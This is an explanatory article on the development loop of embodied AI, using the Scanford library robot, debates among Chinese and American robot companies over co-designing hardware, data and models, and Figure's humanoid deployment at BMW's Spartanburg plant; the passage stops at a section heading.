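# Embodied AI as a closed loop of robot hardware, training data, models and real-world deployment

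## How the development loop works, shown with a library robot

Embodied AI, or physical AI, is artificial intelligence that acts on the world through a body, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a humanoid. Factories have used robots for decades, but most of those machines work in spaces that engineers arranged to rule out surprises. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), calls this joint design of robot and workspace a hallmark of classical automation. Embodied AI has to work where objects lie in unplanned places and the light changes, so the robot must act on whatever its sensors pick up. Nobody can write rules for every case in advance, so developers increasingly use models that learn from data.

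Making such a robot useful takes hardware, training data, a model and deployment (work in a real setting). Developers rarely get all four right the first time, so they build a robot, collect data, train a model, put the robot to work, and use what they learn to revise the rest. This repeated cycle is the development loop. Developers also call its data side a "data flywheel", because a working robot produces data that can make it work better. Many developers argue for co-design, which means choosing the four parts together instead of one after another, because a weakness in one part limits what the others can achieve. The part that sets the limit at a given time is the lagging part.

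### The four parts

A robot's hardware gives it its embodiment, meaning its particular joints, hands and sensors and where they are placed. Embodiment determines what the robot can sense and do, and even a small change can affect both. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a technical survey, gives the example of replacing a rigid fingertip with a soft pad, which changes both the grip and the measurements the fingertip produces on contact.

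Training data often consist of demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task. In many of them, the person controls the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. In others, people work without a robot, using hand-held grippers, gloves or head cameras. These robot-free data cost less to collect but lack information that only a robot's body can supply, such as the forces in its joints.

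The policy is the model that turns sensor readings into actions. It can be a small model trained for one task or a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually train a VLA broadly first, then train it further for particular tasks, often on data from deployment. This further training is called post-training.

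In deployment, the robot performs rollouts, which are attempts at a task using its own policy. An intervention occurs when a person stops the robot, resets it or takes over. Interventions require labour, but their recordings are valuable because they show when the policy was not good enough. Uptime, the share of scheduled time in which the robot is able to work, limits both its output and the supply of new data.

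### A fast loop inside a slow one

In closed-loop control, an idea older than the flywheel, a robot uses its sensors to correct its movements from moment to moment. Gammelli and colleagues describe this in a four-rotor drone. Its flight controller often makes around 200 corrections a second, using motion sensors that may report 1,000 times a second. A planner above it updates the route about 10 times a second, and a three-dimensional map of the surroundings refreshes about twice a second. None of this changes the drone's software, so it follows the same rules on its next flight.

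The development loop changes the rules by which the robot chooses its actions. Another survey titled *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that places a mug. A new camera image can change the robot's next action without changing its model's parameters. Training on a recording of the attempt changes the parameters, and so the robot's later behaviour. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) puts the fast loop at milliseconds to seconds and the slow development loop at hours to months.

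A robot can have excellent closed-loop control without a development loop. Its policy then stays fixed after it ships, and Nguyen and colleagues expect such a policy to degrade as the robot's surroundings, users and body change.

The two loops also need different diagnoses. Gao and colleagues imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The recording shows that the grasp failed, but not why. The robot may have used an old estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grip, or moved too late. More demonstrations would help correct a poor choice of grip but would do little for a slow motor.

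### How a policy learns, and where it fails

Most of these policies begin with imitation learning, which adjusts the model until its output at each recorded moment matches what the demonstrator did. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task, a reward scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This can produce movements that no demonstrator showed, but every real attempt takes robot time and often requires a person to reset the scene. Developers often combine the two methods, starting with imitation.

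A well-known weakness of imitation is that small errors can compound. Suppose a person demonstrates picking up a cup a hundred times, and the hand always approaches cleanly. If the trained policy drifts a centimetre to the left, no demonstration shows what to do from there, so its next action is likely to be worse. That action carries the hand further out, where the policy is even less accurate. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own actions lead to.

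The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, developers let the policy run, ask an expert for the correct action in the situations the policy reached, add those answers to the dataset, train again, and repeat. This small development loop shows why deployment data can be more useful than the same amount of new demonstrations, because the deployment data come from situations where the policy goes wrong.

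Conditions can also change without any error by the robot. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained policies on several camera positions, then tested them on a real robot from positions left out of training. On a task that required precisely aligning a pair of headphones, a policy with ordinary mixed-view training succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, while the paper's improved method succeeded in 14 of 30. The improved method succeeded in all 30 attempts at approaching a laptop lid, a larger target that allows more error.

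The wording of instructions also affects performance. The benchmark *Colosseum V2* (2026) includes a two-armed test of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Compared with the original wording, paraphrased instructions cut its success rate by 63.6%, and random English words cut it by 91.2%. These changes barely affected ACT, an older imitation model, and the researchers suspect that it ignores the instruction. A high score on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on unfamiliar ones, as *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) also argues.

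### The loop as an algorithm

Each turn of the development loop starts with the current policy, number *k*, and runs as follows.

1. Deploy policy *k* and let the robot work.
2. Collect the raw data: sensor readings, actions, outcomes and interventions.
3. Filter the data, removing broken recordings and wrong labels.
4. Add what remains to the dataset from earlier turns.
5. Train a candidate policy on the enlarged dataset.
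6. Compare the candidate with policy *k* on a test set kept out of training. If the candidate wins, it becomes policy *k* + 1. If it loses, policy *k* stays in service.

Shanghai AI Laboratory writes the same cycle in four lines, here without some of the superscripts:

```
Bₖ          =  Collect(πₖ, Aₖ)
Dₖ₊₁        =  Dₖ ∪ Curate(Bₖ)
(π̃, Wₖ₊₁)   =  TrainAndCalibrate(Dₖ₊₁, Wₖ)
πₖ₊₁        =  Accept(π̃, πₖ; E)
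```

Here πₖ is the current policy and π̃ is the candidate. Aₖ is the plan for what data to collect, Bₖ is the new batch of data, and Dₖ is the dataset so far. Wₖ is a simulator or a learned model of the world, which the developers recalibrate against the same real data. E is the test set, which must not be used for training or recalibration.

The survey's worked example is a group of drawer-opening robots. *Collect* uploads every operator takeover and every pull whose force looked abnormal, but only a sample of routine successes. *Curate* turns the takeovers into demonstrations of how to recover. *TrainAndCalibrate* retrains the policy and refits the simulated drawer. *Accept* compares the candidate with the frozen previous version on drawers not used in training, both at the site where the failures occurred and at other sites.

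Developers are most tempted to skip the *Accept* line, but a lower prediction error on held-out recordings can't replace trials. The Shanghai survey cites a study, robomimic, in which the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the lowest error did significantly worse in rollouts than the checkpoint that performed best there. Developers also need to run many trials. Even if a robot succeeds in 20 out of 20 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Two more successes in 20 attempts are very weak evidence that a candidate is better than its predecessor.

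A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if it is never used for training. Each time developers keep the candidate that scores best on E, they fit the policy a little more closely to E. The Shanghai laboratory recommends refreshing the set from time to time and reserving a final set for reporting.

In practice the decision has more than two outcomes. *RoboLineage* (2026), a record-keeping system for robot data, allows review before release, a return to an earlier policy, or another round of data collection. It also keeps rejected recordings for failure analysis. The Shanghai survey's procedure first releases an accepted policy to a small group of supervised robots while others keep running the old version. It breaks the results down by hardware configuration, because a better average can hide a decline on one type of gripper.

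Repeating the loop more times does not guarantee more improvement. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) includes a simple version of the loop as a comparison method. In each of 20 rounds, the robot made 20 attempts, and the researchers added the successful ones to the training data, which included the original demonstrations, and retrained the policy. The success rate rose at first and then levelled off, which may be partly because failed attempts were discarded. Gao and colleagues note, about a method for generating demonstrations in simulation, that keeping only successful attempts biases the data towards what was already feasible. The hard cases, which the policy most needs, tend to be left out.

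### What the formula leaves constant

In the four lines above, the policy, the dataset, the simulator and the collection plan each have an index, so they can all change from one turn of the loop to the next. The robot has no symbol. Its hands, cameras and motors stay fixed, so the loop improves a model for one particular body.

Co-design also makes the robot's body a variable. If Hₖ is the hardware, the first line becomes Collect(πₖ, Hₖ, Aₖ), and the loop needs another step to produce Hₖ₊₁ from what was learned in deployment. Nguyen and colleagues come close to this. They describe a deployed humanoid by its policy, perception, memory, planning workflow and body, and treat all five as changeable by an update. Their "body" includes the robot's shape as well as the calibration and the state of its sensors and actuators.

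Changing the robot's hardware complicates every other step of the loop. Old data came from the old body, so some of it may no longer show the right images or actions. The Shanghai laboratory notes that an extra camera may reveal a contact that was previously out of sight, but also changes the policy's inputs and hence the training data. The acceptance test becomes harder to interpret, too. If a new policy on a new hand beats an old policy on an old hand, the result does not show which change caused the improvement. The survey recommends two comparisons: running the same policy on both bodies to measure how well it transfers, and giving each body an equal retraining budget to test the whole design. Reporting both guards against mistaking a lucky match between one policy and one hand for better hardware.

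The type of failure should determine what to change. In the survey's drawer example, the robot's fingers may hide the handle just before contact, and a new camera angle or a touch sensor could supply the missing information. If the robot measures the drawer's resistance but cannot ease off quickly enough, the fault lies in the transmission or the controller. More training looks like the right fix only if the robot has the information it needs and can carry out the right movement, but still chooses badly.

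Training can even do harm when the problem is in the hardware. For example, a loose camera mount shifts every image slightly. If the policy is retrained on each deviation, it may learn to compensate for the shift, which hides the fault while the mount gets looser. The Shanghai laboratory advises repairing and recalibrating the hardware in such cases, and collecting new demonstrations only for situations that are new to the robot, such as a bottle cap of an unfamiliar shape.

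The same survey offers a rule for spending the next unit of effort: pick the option *x* with the largest expected improvement per unit of cost,

```
x*  =  argmax  E[ΔJ | x] / c(x)
```

where ΔJ is the change in the robot's performance under held-out conditions and c(x) is the cost of collecting, filtering and learning from *x*. The options that the survey lists are a new site, a calibration experiment, corrective demonstrations, simulated scenarios and further test trials. Put a new gripper on that list and the rule covers co-design. It also becomes much harder to apply, because nobody can estimate what the gripper is worth without building it and retraining for it.

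### Scanford in the library

Scanford, a library robot, shows the loop at a scale small enough to inspect easily. Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it at Stanford University with a colleague from the Toyota Research Institute, and describe it in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*. The robot spent two weeks in the East Asia Library, checking which books were on the shelves. A full inventory by hand takes five librarians about nine months, so the library can do one only every 10 to 15 years. The books are mostly in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and many have faded, damaged or half-hidden labels.

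The hardware is a commercially available robot arm on a wheeled base, with a camera at the wrist and a laser scanner on the base. At each stop, the arm moves through a list of preset heights and photographs every shelf. The base then rolls forward 30 centimetres, about half the width covered by a photograph, and the arm starts again. Wheels slip, so the robot's estimate of its position drifts. The software corrects for this by finding the shelves on either side of the aisle in the laser data and steering the base back to the middle.

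The part of Scanford that learns is Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model that takes images and text and outputs text. Unlike a VLA, it doesn't output movements. Scanford passes it each photograph, and its job is to list the titles and call numbers from left to right.

Scanford needs no human annotation because it checks those answers against the library's catalogue, which lists the books that belong in each section, in order. The catalogue cannot label the photographs on its own, because books may be on loan or stored elsewhere. The software therefore gives the model the photograph and a list of candidate books, then checks that each title in the answer resembles a catalogue entry closely enough and that neighbouring books follow the catalogue's order. Photographs that pass become training data, and the software discards the rest. It kept 5,019 of 8,232 labelled images. The Shanghai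 survey observes that flywheels have worked best where a robot can easily detect success. Early efforts concentrated on grasping for this reason, since a gripper can register whether it is holding something, much as Scanford can check its answers against the catalogue.

Scanford has the first five steps of the general algorithm but lacks the sixth. After each deployment, the researchers trained the model on all the data that had passed the filter so far, then used the updated model in the next deployment without requiring it to beat the previous one. Every round of training started from the original Qwen model, so a bad round could not permanently damage the weights. However, any wrong labels that passed the filter would still have stayed in the dataset.

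The researchers kept 71 hand-labelled photographs from 10 shelves out of training to use as a test set. On these, book identification rose from 32.0% to 71.8%. (The body of the paper gives the starting point as 32.4%, which fits 23 correct photographs out of 71.) With so few photographs, the final figure is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, but the improvement is much larger than that. The researchers also tested the model on text unrelated to libraries, using the hardest cases from two public benchmarks.

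| Test | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after library data | Gemini, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book identification | 32.4% | 71.8% | 43.7% |
| English text recognition | 24.8% | 46.6% | 30.7% |
| Chinese text recognition | 30.8% | 38.0% | 3.4% |

The improvement in English is surprising because the shelves hold mainly East Asian books. Grannen and colleagues attribute it to the messy photographs. Pictures taken in library aisles often have blur, poor resolution and hidden lettering, which are rare in the tidy internet data used to train such models.

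Most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of deployment, about 1,350 images, after which the curves flattened. Grannen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning alone may not be enough to make the model fully reliable. The filter may also have contributed to the plateau, though they did not test this, because a photograph that the model misreads badly fails the catalogue check and is left out of training, so the hardest labels are the most likely to be missing.

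Scanford covered 2,103 shelves in ten days, on duty for four hours a day. Librarians estimated that the same work would have taken them 18.7 hours, so the robot was slower than the people it replaced. Someone also had to recentre it in the aisle 26 times, which took under five minutes each time. A slow robot may still be useful to a library that cannot spare the staff at all.

Scanford is also an easy case for the loop, partly because its model does not control the robot's movements. When Qwen misreads a title, the arm still goes to the next preset height and takes the next picture. The error has no effect on what the camera sees afterwards, so errors cannot compound as they do in a policy that controls movement. This difference matters for robots that handle objects. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) applies the loop to policies that control robots' movements, across a whole fleet.

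The reading model was the only part of Scanford that learned. The researchers programmed the navigation by hand, and the arm, base and sensors stayed the same for the whole two weeks. People had to intervene six times in the first week and twenty times in the second, even though the reading model was improving. Twelve of those twenty interventions came on one day, when the robot reached a run of shelves only three tiers high instead of the usual seven and people had to keep putting it back on course. Grannen and colleagues suspect that the low shelves gave the laser scanner a noisier outline to steer by. Because training updated only the reading model, neither more book photographs nor those twelve corrections could improve the robot's navigation.

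## Why developers want to design the four parts together

Scanford's builders could leave the arm and base alone for two weeks because the arm only had to hold up a camera. Makers of robots that grip and assemble things have less freedom to do this. A robot's ability to drive a screw depends on its fingers, what its cameras can see past them, and whether its training data includes recordings of those same fingers turning a screw. A growing number of developers conclude that one team should design all four parts. Several Chinese developers gave their reasons in 数智前线's 2026 report *所有具身智能公司，都在争夺同一个数据闭环* ("Every embodied AI company is fighting for the same data loop").

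Developers' argument for designing the four parts together combines engineering and business claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The engineering claims concern questions such as where useful data come from and whether a company can buy parts that are good enough. The business claims concern who moves fastest and who ends up with something competitors can't copy. Most of the people making the argument work for robot companies, and they tend to move from the engineering claims to the business claims without distinguishing them.

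### The engineering claims

Luo Jianlan, chief scientist of the Shanghai humanoid robot maker AgiBot, believes that a robot model must be built on recordings of real interaction, including failures, corrections and rare events. He says these recordings come mainly from deployment. In Cheng's edited interview *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, Luo argues that most so-called foundation models for robots are existing open models with a layer of teleoperated demonstrations on top. He accepts that any data help while real data are so scarce, but he expects a model trained only on simulation or video to reach a limit.

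Luo also describes what success would look like, which makes his claim easier to test than most. A company putting robots into convenience stores might need a great deal of interaction data for the first 20 shops, but by the hundredth, a new shop should need almost none. If the data needed per shop never falls, the company is growing without a flywheel. Luo presents this example as the ideal, gives no figures from real shops, and says nobody can yet calculate how much data it takes to get there.

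Galbot, a Beijing robot company, wants to develop all four parts itself but disagrees with Luo about data. In China Daily's *Galbot banks on Sim2Real for expansion* (2025), its co-founder Zhang Zhizheng presented synthetic data, made in simulation, as the way around the cost of scaling up. So the case for co-design doesn't depend on Luo's view of deployment. Simulated data also connect the parts, because a simulator has to reproduce the robot's actual body.

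Ding Wenchao, co-founder and chief scientist of the Chinese company TARS, compares hardware makers to the early layers of a neural network. During training, a correction signal called the gradient is calculated from the error at the output and passed back through the layers. If it dies out on the way, the early layers don't learn. Ding argues that the needs of models and applications have similarly not yet reached the people who make robot joints and hands, so the parts on the market fall short of what large-scale use requires.

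TARS therefore decided to build its own robot hand. It treats the fingertip sensors, the shape of the hardware, the data collection method and the model's speed on the robot as one problem. At the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, it showed a hand with 21 independently moving joints. The hand copies the bone layout of a human hand so that recordings of human hands transfer to it more accurately. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes the hand spelling out all 26 letters in sign language. This demonstrates fine control of posture but involves no gripping, so it doesn't establish whether the hand is better than one TARS could have bought.

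Better support for Ding comes from people with no stake in TARS. Xu was chief operating officer of K-Scale Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tried to build affordable humanoids and shut down in late 2025. In *6 lessons I learned watching a robotics startup die from the inside* (2026), Xu reports finding no off-the-shelf actuators (the motor units that drive a robot's joints) that simply worked for walking, and says every team with a legged robot designs its own hardware. According to ITES's *Dexterous Hands* (2026), the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, answering questions ahead of its stock-market listing, named two barriers to selling humanoids in large numbers, which were how well models generalise and the dexterity and durability of the hand.

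Luo seems to disagree with Ding. He calls today's hardware "basically sufficient" and says the main bottleneck is the data loop. But he means sufficient for building a loop around specific tasks, which a team can choose to suit its hardware, while Ding is talking about use at scale. Luo also works for a company that builds its own robots, so the hardware he finds sufficient may already be adapted to the model.

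When colleagues tell Mu Yao, an assistant professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that one of his ideas can't be done, he goes to the data collection site to check how they have mounted the overhead camera, where the body sensors sit and how the human operator works around them. He has yet to see a wrist camera placement that satisfies him, and he thinks a team that can master this equipment itself should do so. His reasoning holds up well, because camera placement limits which ideas a team can try. No later choice of model can recover a contact that the cameras missed, as when the robot's fingers hide the drawer handle.

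Hardware changes also affect the software. Dexterity, an American robot company, points out that moving one sensor changes the perception software, the calibration and the control loop. But owning the sensors would not have been enough for Mu, who had trouble collecting good touch data at all. He tried with several institutions to build a dataset of touch recordings, found the results heartbreaking, and turned to simulated touch and force instead. His team then managed screw threads, gear meshing and soft clothing with simulated data.

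Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, sorted the obstacles into three "walls" in a talk at a Shanghai forum in July 2026, as 董 reported in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. The data wall is the scarcity and cost of real interaction data. The representation wall is the lack of a common way to describe physical events across tasks, places and robots. The feedback wall is the burden of learning by trial, because a failed attempt takes time and can break a part or the whole machine. Yao proposes a "full-stack" company, which can tune hardware, chips, models, control and deployment to fit one another.

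The representation wall is the least obvious of these, but one company's account offers some evidence for it. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) recounts what Liu Dong, chief executive of XYZ Embodied AI, said about his company's attempt to train on a raw mix of more than 200,000 data points from over 20 brands of robot. The result was unusable. Training became feasible only after the company built its own platform to convert every camera view and joint reading into a single format. Even robots of the same model can differ noticeably between production batches.

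Yao had a commercial interest in the remedy he proposed. He chairs Maniformer, a data-services company that grew out of AgiBot, and the two companies hosted the forum. His remedy also follows less directly from the representation wall than from the other two. A company with one robot body can avoid the problem of mixed data by using only data from that body. A good common representation would reduce that advantage and weaken one reason for building the body in house.

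### Speed and defensibility

Wang He, Galbot's chief technology officer, expects every trade secret in the field to become common knowledge eventually, and today's giant companies to be able to do the work. In his view, a start-up's only advantage is speed. Waiting for somebody else to improve a part would use up that advantage, so he wants to control any hardware that others do badly.

*Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by sotaletters, describes researchers whose AI agents write code quickly but who must wait two weeks for a supplier to restock the replacement for a burned-out motor. Keeping a spare would avoid that delay without making motors in house. The case for making parts in house is stronger when a part needs redesigning, because a supplier would have to take on new engineering for a customer who may want only a few dozen units.

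Another claim is that private data protects a company from competitors. Gao Jiyang of the Chinese robot company Galaxea estimated in an interview with the electronics-industry newspaper CENA (2026) that 99% of the data for language models is publicly available, while 99% of the data for embodied AI is private. On this view, a company that collects its own data owns something its rivals can't download. Many in the industry point to Tesla's car fleet as the example to follow, since a rival would have to spend the same years and money to catch up. Wang expects recipes to leak, so the two views are compatible only if the data stays private after the recipes become public.

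Neither claim has much to do with whether the robot works. Keeping a gripper's recordings secret does not help it hold a cup better, and sharing them might well speed up the whole field. The engineering case is only that the people who choose the fingers should know what the model needs. One company need not own everything for that to happen, since two companies could share drawings, test robots and recordings of failures.

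Partnerships tend to run into trouble over the last item. CNMRA, a Chinese mobile-robot industry alliance, notes that a company that supplies only the model has difficulty finding out when robots err and which actions fail, because that information is generated by someone else's machine on the customer's site. A contract could in principle grant access to it, but companies that have tried partnerships and given them up evidently doubt that a contract is enough.

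### The move to integrated companies

In 2025 the Chinese industry was still divided between companies making robot "brains" and companies making bodies. By July 2026, 数智前线 reported, more of them were making both, along with their own data-collection equipment and sometimes hands and joints. The American humanoid maker Figure chose to develop its own AI earlier. In February 2025 its founder, Brett Adcock, ended an agreement with OpenAI to develop AI models for Figure's robots. "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware," he said, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership* (2025).

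In 2026, companies known for software bought robot makers. Amazon bought the humanoid start-up Fauna Robotics, and Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, paid about $900 million for Mentee Robotics. In April, Skild AI bought the robotics division of Zebra Technologies, formerly Fetch Robotics, whose robots already work in warehouses.

The Skild purchase is the most instructive, because Skild's product is a single model meant to run any robot. In its announcement, Skild AI (2026) criticises software built around a particular body because changing the hardware means "largely starting from scratch". It bought the division partly to feed its "data flywheel" with more varied data. It also wanted the software that coordinates fleets, according to Bloomberg's *Skild AI Acquires Zebra Technologies’ Robotics Automation Unit* (2026). Skild therefore integrated deployment with its model while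 arguing against fitting the model to one body, which shows that a company can have integration without co-design, although the two often occur together.

OpenAI has returned to robotics with a greater focus on hardware. Its earlier robotics team trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019. The company had closed the team by 2021, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a lack of data. On 19 September 2026 OpenAI's website listed 27 jobs under "robotics", up from 11 in May, according to *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The jobs include gear designers and engineers for test benches that measure a motor's torque and heat. One advertisement, *Technical Program Manager, Actuators*, covers actuator work from system goals to production readiness, including motors, gears, sensing, electronics and firmware.

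虎嗅网 reads this as an attempt to control the data by controlling the body, since sensors determine what a robot can record and actuators determine which movements it can repeat. It cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked and placed blocks successfully in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a jigsaw task requiring precise contact in only 2 of 20. That suggests the difficulty is moving towards contact and force. The test doesn't show that better actuators would close the gap, because a slow or badly trained policy also fails at insertion. The article is inferring the motives. Job advertisements show what a company intends to build, and by September OpenAI had announced no robot product.

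The jobs are also relevant to Luo's claim. OpenAI is hiring people to run a large site of data-collection stations that must operate with almost no downtime. These stations can produce real interaction data without any customers. The recordings may lack the unexpected events of a working shop, but a company with enough money can evidently pay to get part of the loop running before it deploys anything.

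Some companies still specialise. Skild AI also supplies its model through the established robot makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots. But even Embo (2026), which raised $110 million in November to build a "brain" for robots, plans to train its model first on internet video and then refine it on experience from its own fleet of humanoids.

### What integration costs

K-Scale Labs shows how expensive hardware can be for a small company. When Xu arrived, it had no relationships with manufacturers, no quality control and no logistics. It had to negotiate price, minimum orders and schedules separately with each contract manufacturer, and Xu says a unit can cost $800 or $2,400 depending on the relationship. Meanwhile the company spent months trying to make the robot walk properly. Investors lost interest, and it never closed its next round of funding. This is one former executive's account,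 and he blames unrealistic deadlines as much as hardware. His experience still counts against Wang's argument about speed, since a start-up may spend longer building its own parts than it would have spent waiting for a supplier.

Xu complains that K-Scale neglected hardware in favour of the model, but he does not conclude that companies should leave hardware to others. The team argued at length about whether to fit end stops, pieces of metal that prevent a joint from turning too far. Opponents said that the policy should learn the limits, and that stops added cost and weight. Xu replies that end stops are there for when the software fails. K-Scale made both the robot and its software and still struggled to agree on a basic safety part, so having both in one company does not guarantee that they will be designed together.

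Specialised suppliers also know things that a newcomer would have to learn for itself. Robot hands on the market have from 6 to 42 independent joints. Hand makers told CENA (2026) in August that extra joints raise the cost and complicate control, and that beyond some point they can lower the success rate on real work. One maker put the useful number at around 20. A supplier can apply such lessons for many customers and spread the cost of its tooling across them.

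Supply may be improving too. In August 2026, ITES, which runs an industrial trade fair in Shenzhen, put annual demand for dexterous hands at 70,000 and production at under 20,000. A shortage like that gives developers a good reason to make their own. But Gasgoo's *From Prototypes to Production* reports that the specialist LinkerBot already ships more than 1,000 hands a month and plans to deliver between 50,000 and 100,000 in 2026. Even the lower figure is over four times what 1,000 a month would yield in a year. If LinkerBot meets its plan, much of the shortage will go away.

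No company is independent of suppliers. Yao's full stack includes chips, but MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a study by a German institute that researches China, finds that the Chinese robot sector depends on Nvidia's chips and software, although it is rapidly moving its hardware supply chain to China. In practice, integration means choosing which parts to bring in-house. Wang's rule, to take over only what others do badly, is more sensible than the slogan.

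The strongest objection to co-design itself is that it commits a company early. A company that fits its data, model and hand to one another makes each of them harder to replace. Sunday Robotics, an American start-up, chose a gripper with three fingers because it covers most practical needs at a fairly low cost, its chief executive told the Shanghai forum. The choice is reasonable, but every hour of recording makes it harder to change. At the same forum, a Physical Intelligence researcher described an alternative, moving some skills from cheap arms to an industrial arm. The case for using one model on many robots depends on this kind of transfer. The harm from early commitment depends on how much of the old data remains useful when the robot's body changes.

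### An illustrative example: twenty robots

A hypothetical company has 20 robots, each scheduled to work 40 hours a week. The robots can work 90% of that time, and half of what they record is good enough to train on.

```
usable hours  =  robots × scheduled hours × uptime × usable share
              =  20 × 40 × 0.9 × 0.5
              =  360 a week
```

If the hardware becomes unreliable and uptime falls to 50%, the yield drops to 200 hours. The people training the model see this as a shortage of data and may ask for more robots. At that uptime, the company would need 36 robots instead of 20 to get back to 360 hours, and the extra 16 would break down as often as the rest. Repairing the existing robots is likely to be cheaper.

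Suppose instead that uptime stays at 90% but only 10% of the recordings are usable. That yields 72 usable hours, far fewer than with the unreliable robots. Every machine is still busy, so the company finds the fault only if it counts the recordings that survive filtering. Wu Wei, chief executive of Manifold AI, told Gasgoo that the embodied AI industry has focused on collecting data and neglected cleaning, labelling and quality control. Some Chinese companies now check recordings while they make them, because an operator can repeat a spoiled demonstration on the spot but not a month later.

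The most damaging case is a hardware improvement. The company has 10,000 hours of stored data, and fitting a better hand to its robots makes 7,000 of those hours unusable. Replacing them takes about 19 weeks at 360 hours a week. It would take 35 weeks with the unreliable robots and 97 with the poor recordings. During those weeks, the policy for the new hand may do worse than the old policy did on the old hand, and an impatient manager could easily decide that the new hand was a mistake.

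Frequent redesign makes this worse. If the company changes the hand every 13 weeks and loses 70% of its stock each time, the stock eventually cycles between about 2,000 and 6,700 hours and never returns to 10,000. With a redesign every 26 weeks, it would peak at about 13,400 hours.

More data alone will rarely justify the change, either. If the new hand raised the usable share of recordings from 50% to 60%, for a yield of 432 hours a week, the company would still need 97 weeks to match the stock of usable data it would have had by keeping the old hand. To be worth adopting, a new hand has to do things the old one couldn't or fail less often. The calculation treats old recordings as either good or worthless, but a team may be able to convert some of them.

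The model and the deployment can lag too, and then the weekly count gives no warning.

| Lagging part | Usable hours a week | What the company notices | Tempting wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware breaks down | 200 | Idle robots and a queue for repairs | Buy more robots |
| Data handling is poor | 72 | Busy robots, few recordings left after filtering | Collect for longer |
| New hand, old data | 360 | New policy worse than the old one for months | Go back to the old hand |
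| Model learns poorly | 360 | More data, same success rate | Collect more of the same |
| Deployment is too narrow | 360 | Good results on site, failures elsewhere | Add shifts at the same site |

Narrow deployment is the hardest problem for developers to spot from inside. Liu Lige, who heads warehouse robotics at the logistics arm of the Chinese retailer JD, says that laboratory recordings mostly show parcels of standard shapes, while a real warehouse has reflective packaging, floppy bags and tangled tape. If 340 of the 360 weekly hours show ordinary boxes going smoothly into ordinary bins, the robots supply about 20 hours of new data.

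Three of the five failures leave the count at 360 hours, so hours are a poor measure of progress. In 智讯智库's *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司* (2026), a column on robots that improve themselves, Chen Youwen suggests instead measuring how long it takes to turn a problem met in the real world into a tested new ability, and how much robot time, computing and labour that uses. Waiting for motors, sorting bad recordings and rebuilding a dataset for a new hand all make the process take longer.

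## Figure's robots at BMW and the redesign that followed

In 2025, humanoid robots made by Figure spent months loading sheet metal at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure says this work changed the design of its next robot. The four-line version of the development loop leaves out this step, in which field experience leads to new robot hardware.

### Loading sheet metal

BMW and Figure announced their agreement in January 2024. BMW told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that it would begin with one robot for technical evaluation and had no timetable. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, hoped to start commercial work by the end of that year. Later in 2024, Figure's second-generation robot, Figure 02, took part in a trial lasting several weeks. BMW Group called the trial a success but said that no Figure robots remained at the plant and that it had set no date for their return.

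When the robots returned, they did the same job, which Figure described in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (November 2025). The robot takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and sets three of them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Conventional robot arms then weld the parts and feed them into the main line.

Figure set three targets. A full cycle could take up to 84 seconds, including 37 for loading after the fixture's door opened. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of the cycles in a shift. The third target was zero interventions per shift. A ten-hour shift fits about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so the second target allows four bad loads per shift. The third is stricter, because the robot would miss it if a worker had to fix even one bad load.

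The hard part was combining speed with precision. After walking to the fixture, the robot had two seconds to place parts within 5 millimetres of the right position. Figure estimates that it took more than 1.2 million steps over more than 200 miles. That comes to about 40 steps per load, each about 27 centimetres long. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the hands are also a centimetre off, twice the permitted error, unless the arms correct for it. Figure therefore worked on foot placement and hand-eye coordination. It also built tools for calibrating robots on site, so that they would all perform alike.

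Figure reported that during an 11-month deployment, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, its robots logged over 1,250 hours of running time. They loaded upwards of 90,000 parts and so helped to build over 30,000 cars, all of them BMW X3s. The company published no result for any of the three targets, as Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) pointed out.

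The totals do allow a rough check on speed. At three parts a load, 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, or one per car.

```
time per load  =  1,250 hours × 3,600 seconds / 30,000 loads
               =  150 seconds
```

The target cycle time was 84 seconds. At that pace, the robot could have completed about 53,600 loads in 1,250 hours. The totals therefore don't show that it met the target, but the gap doesn't prove that the robot was slow, because the runtime may include waiting for parts or for a stopped line.

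### One robot or a fleet

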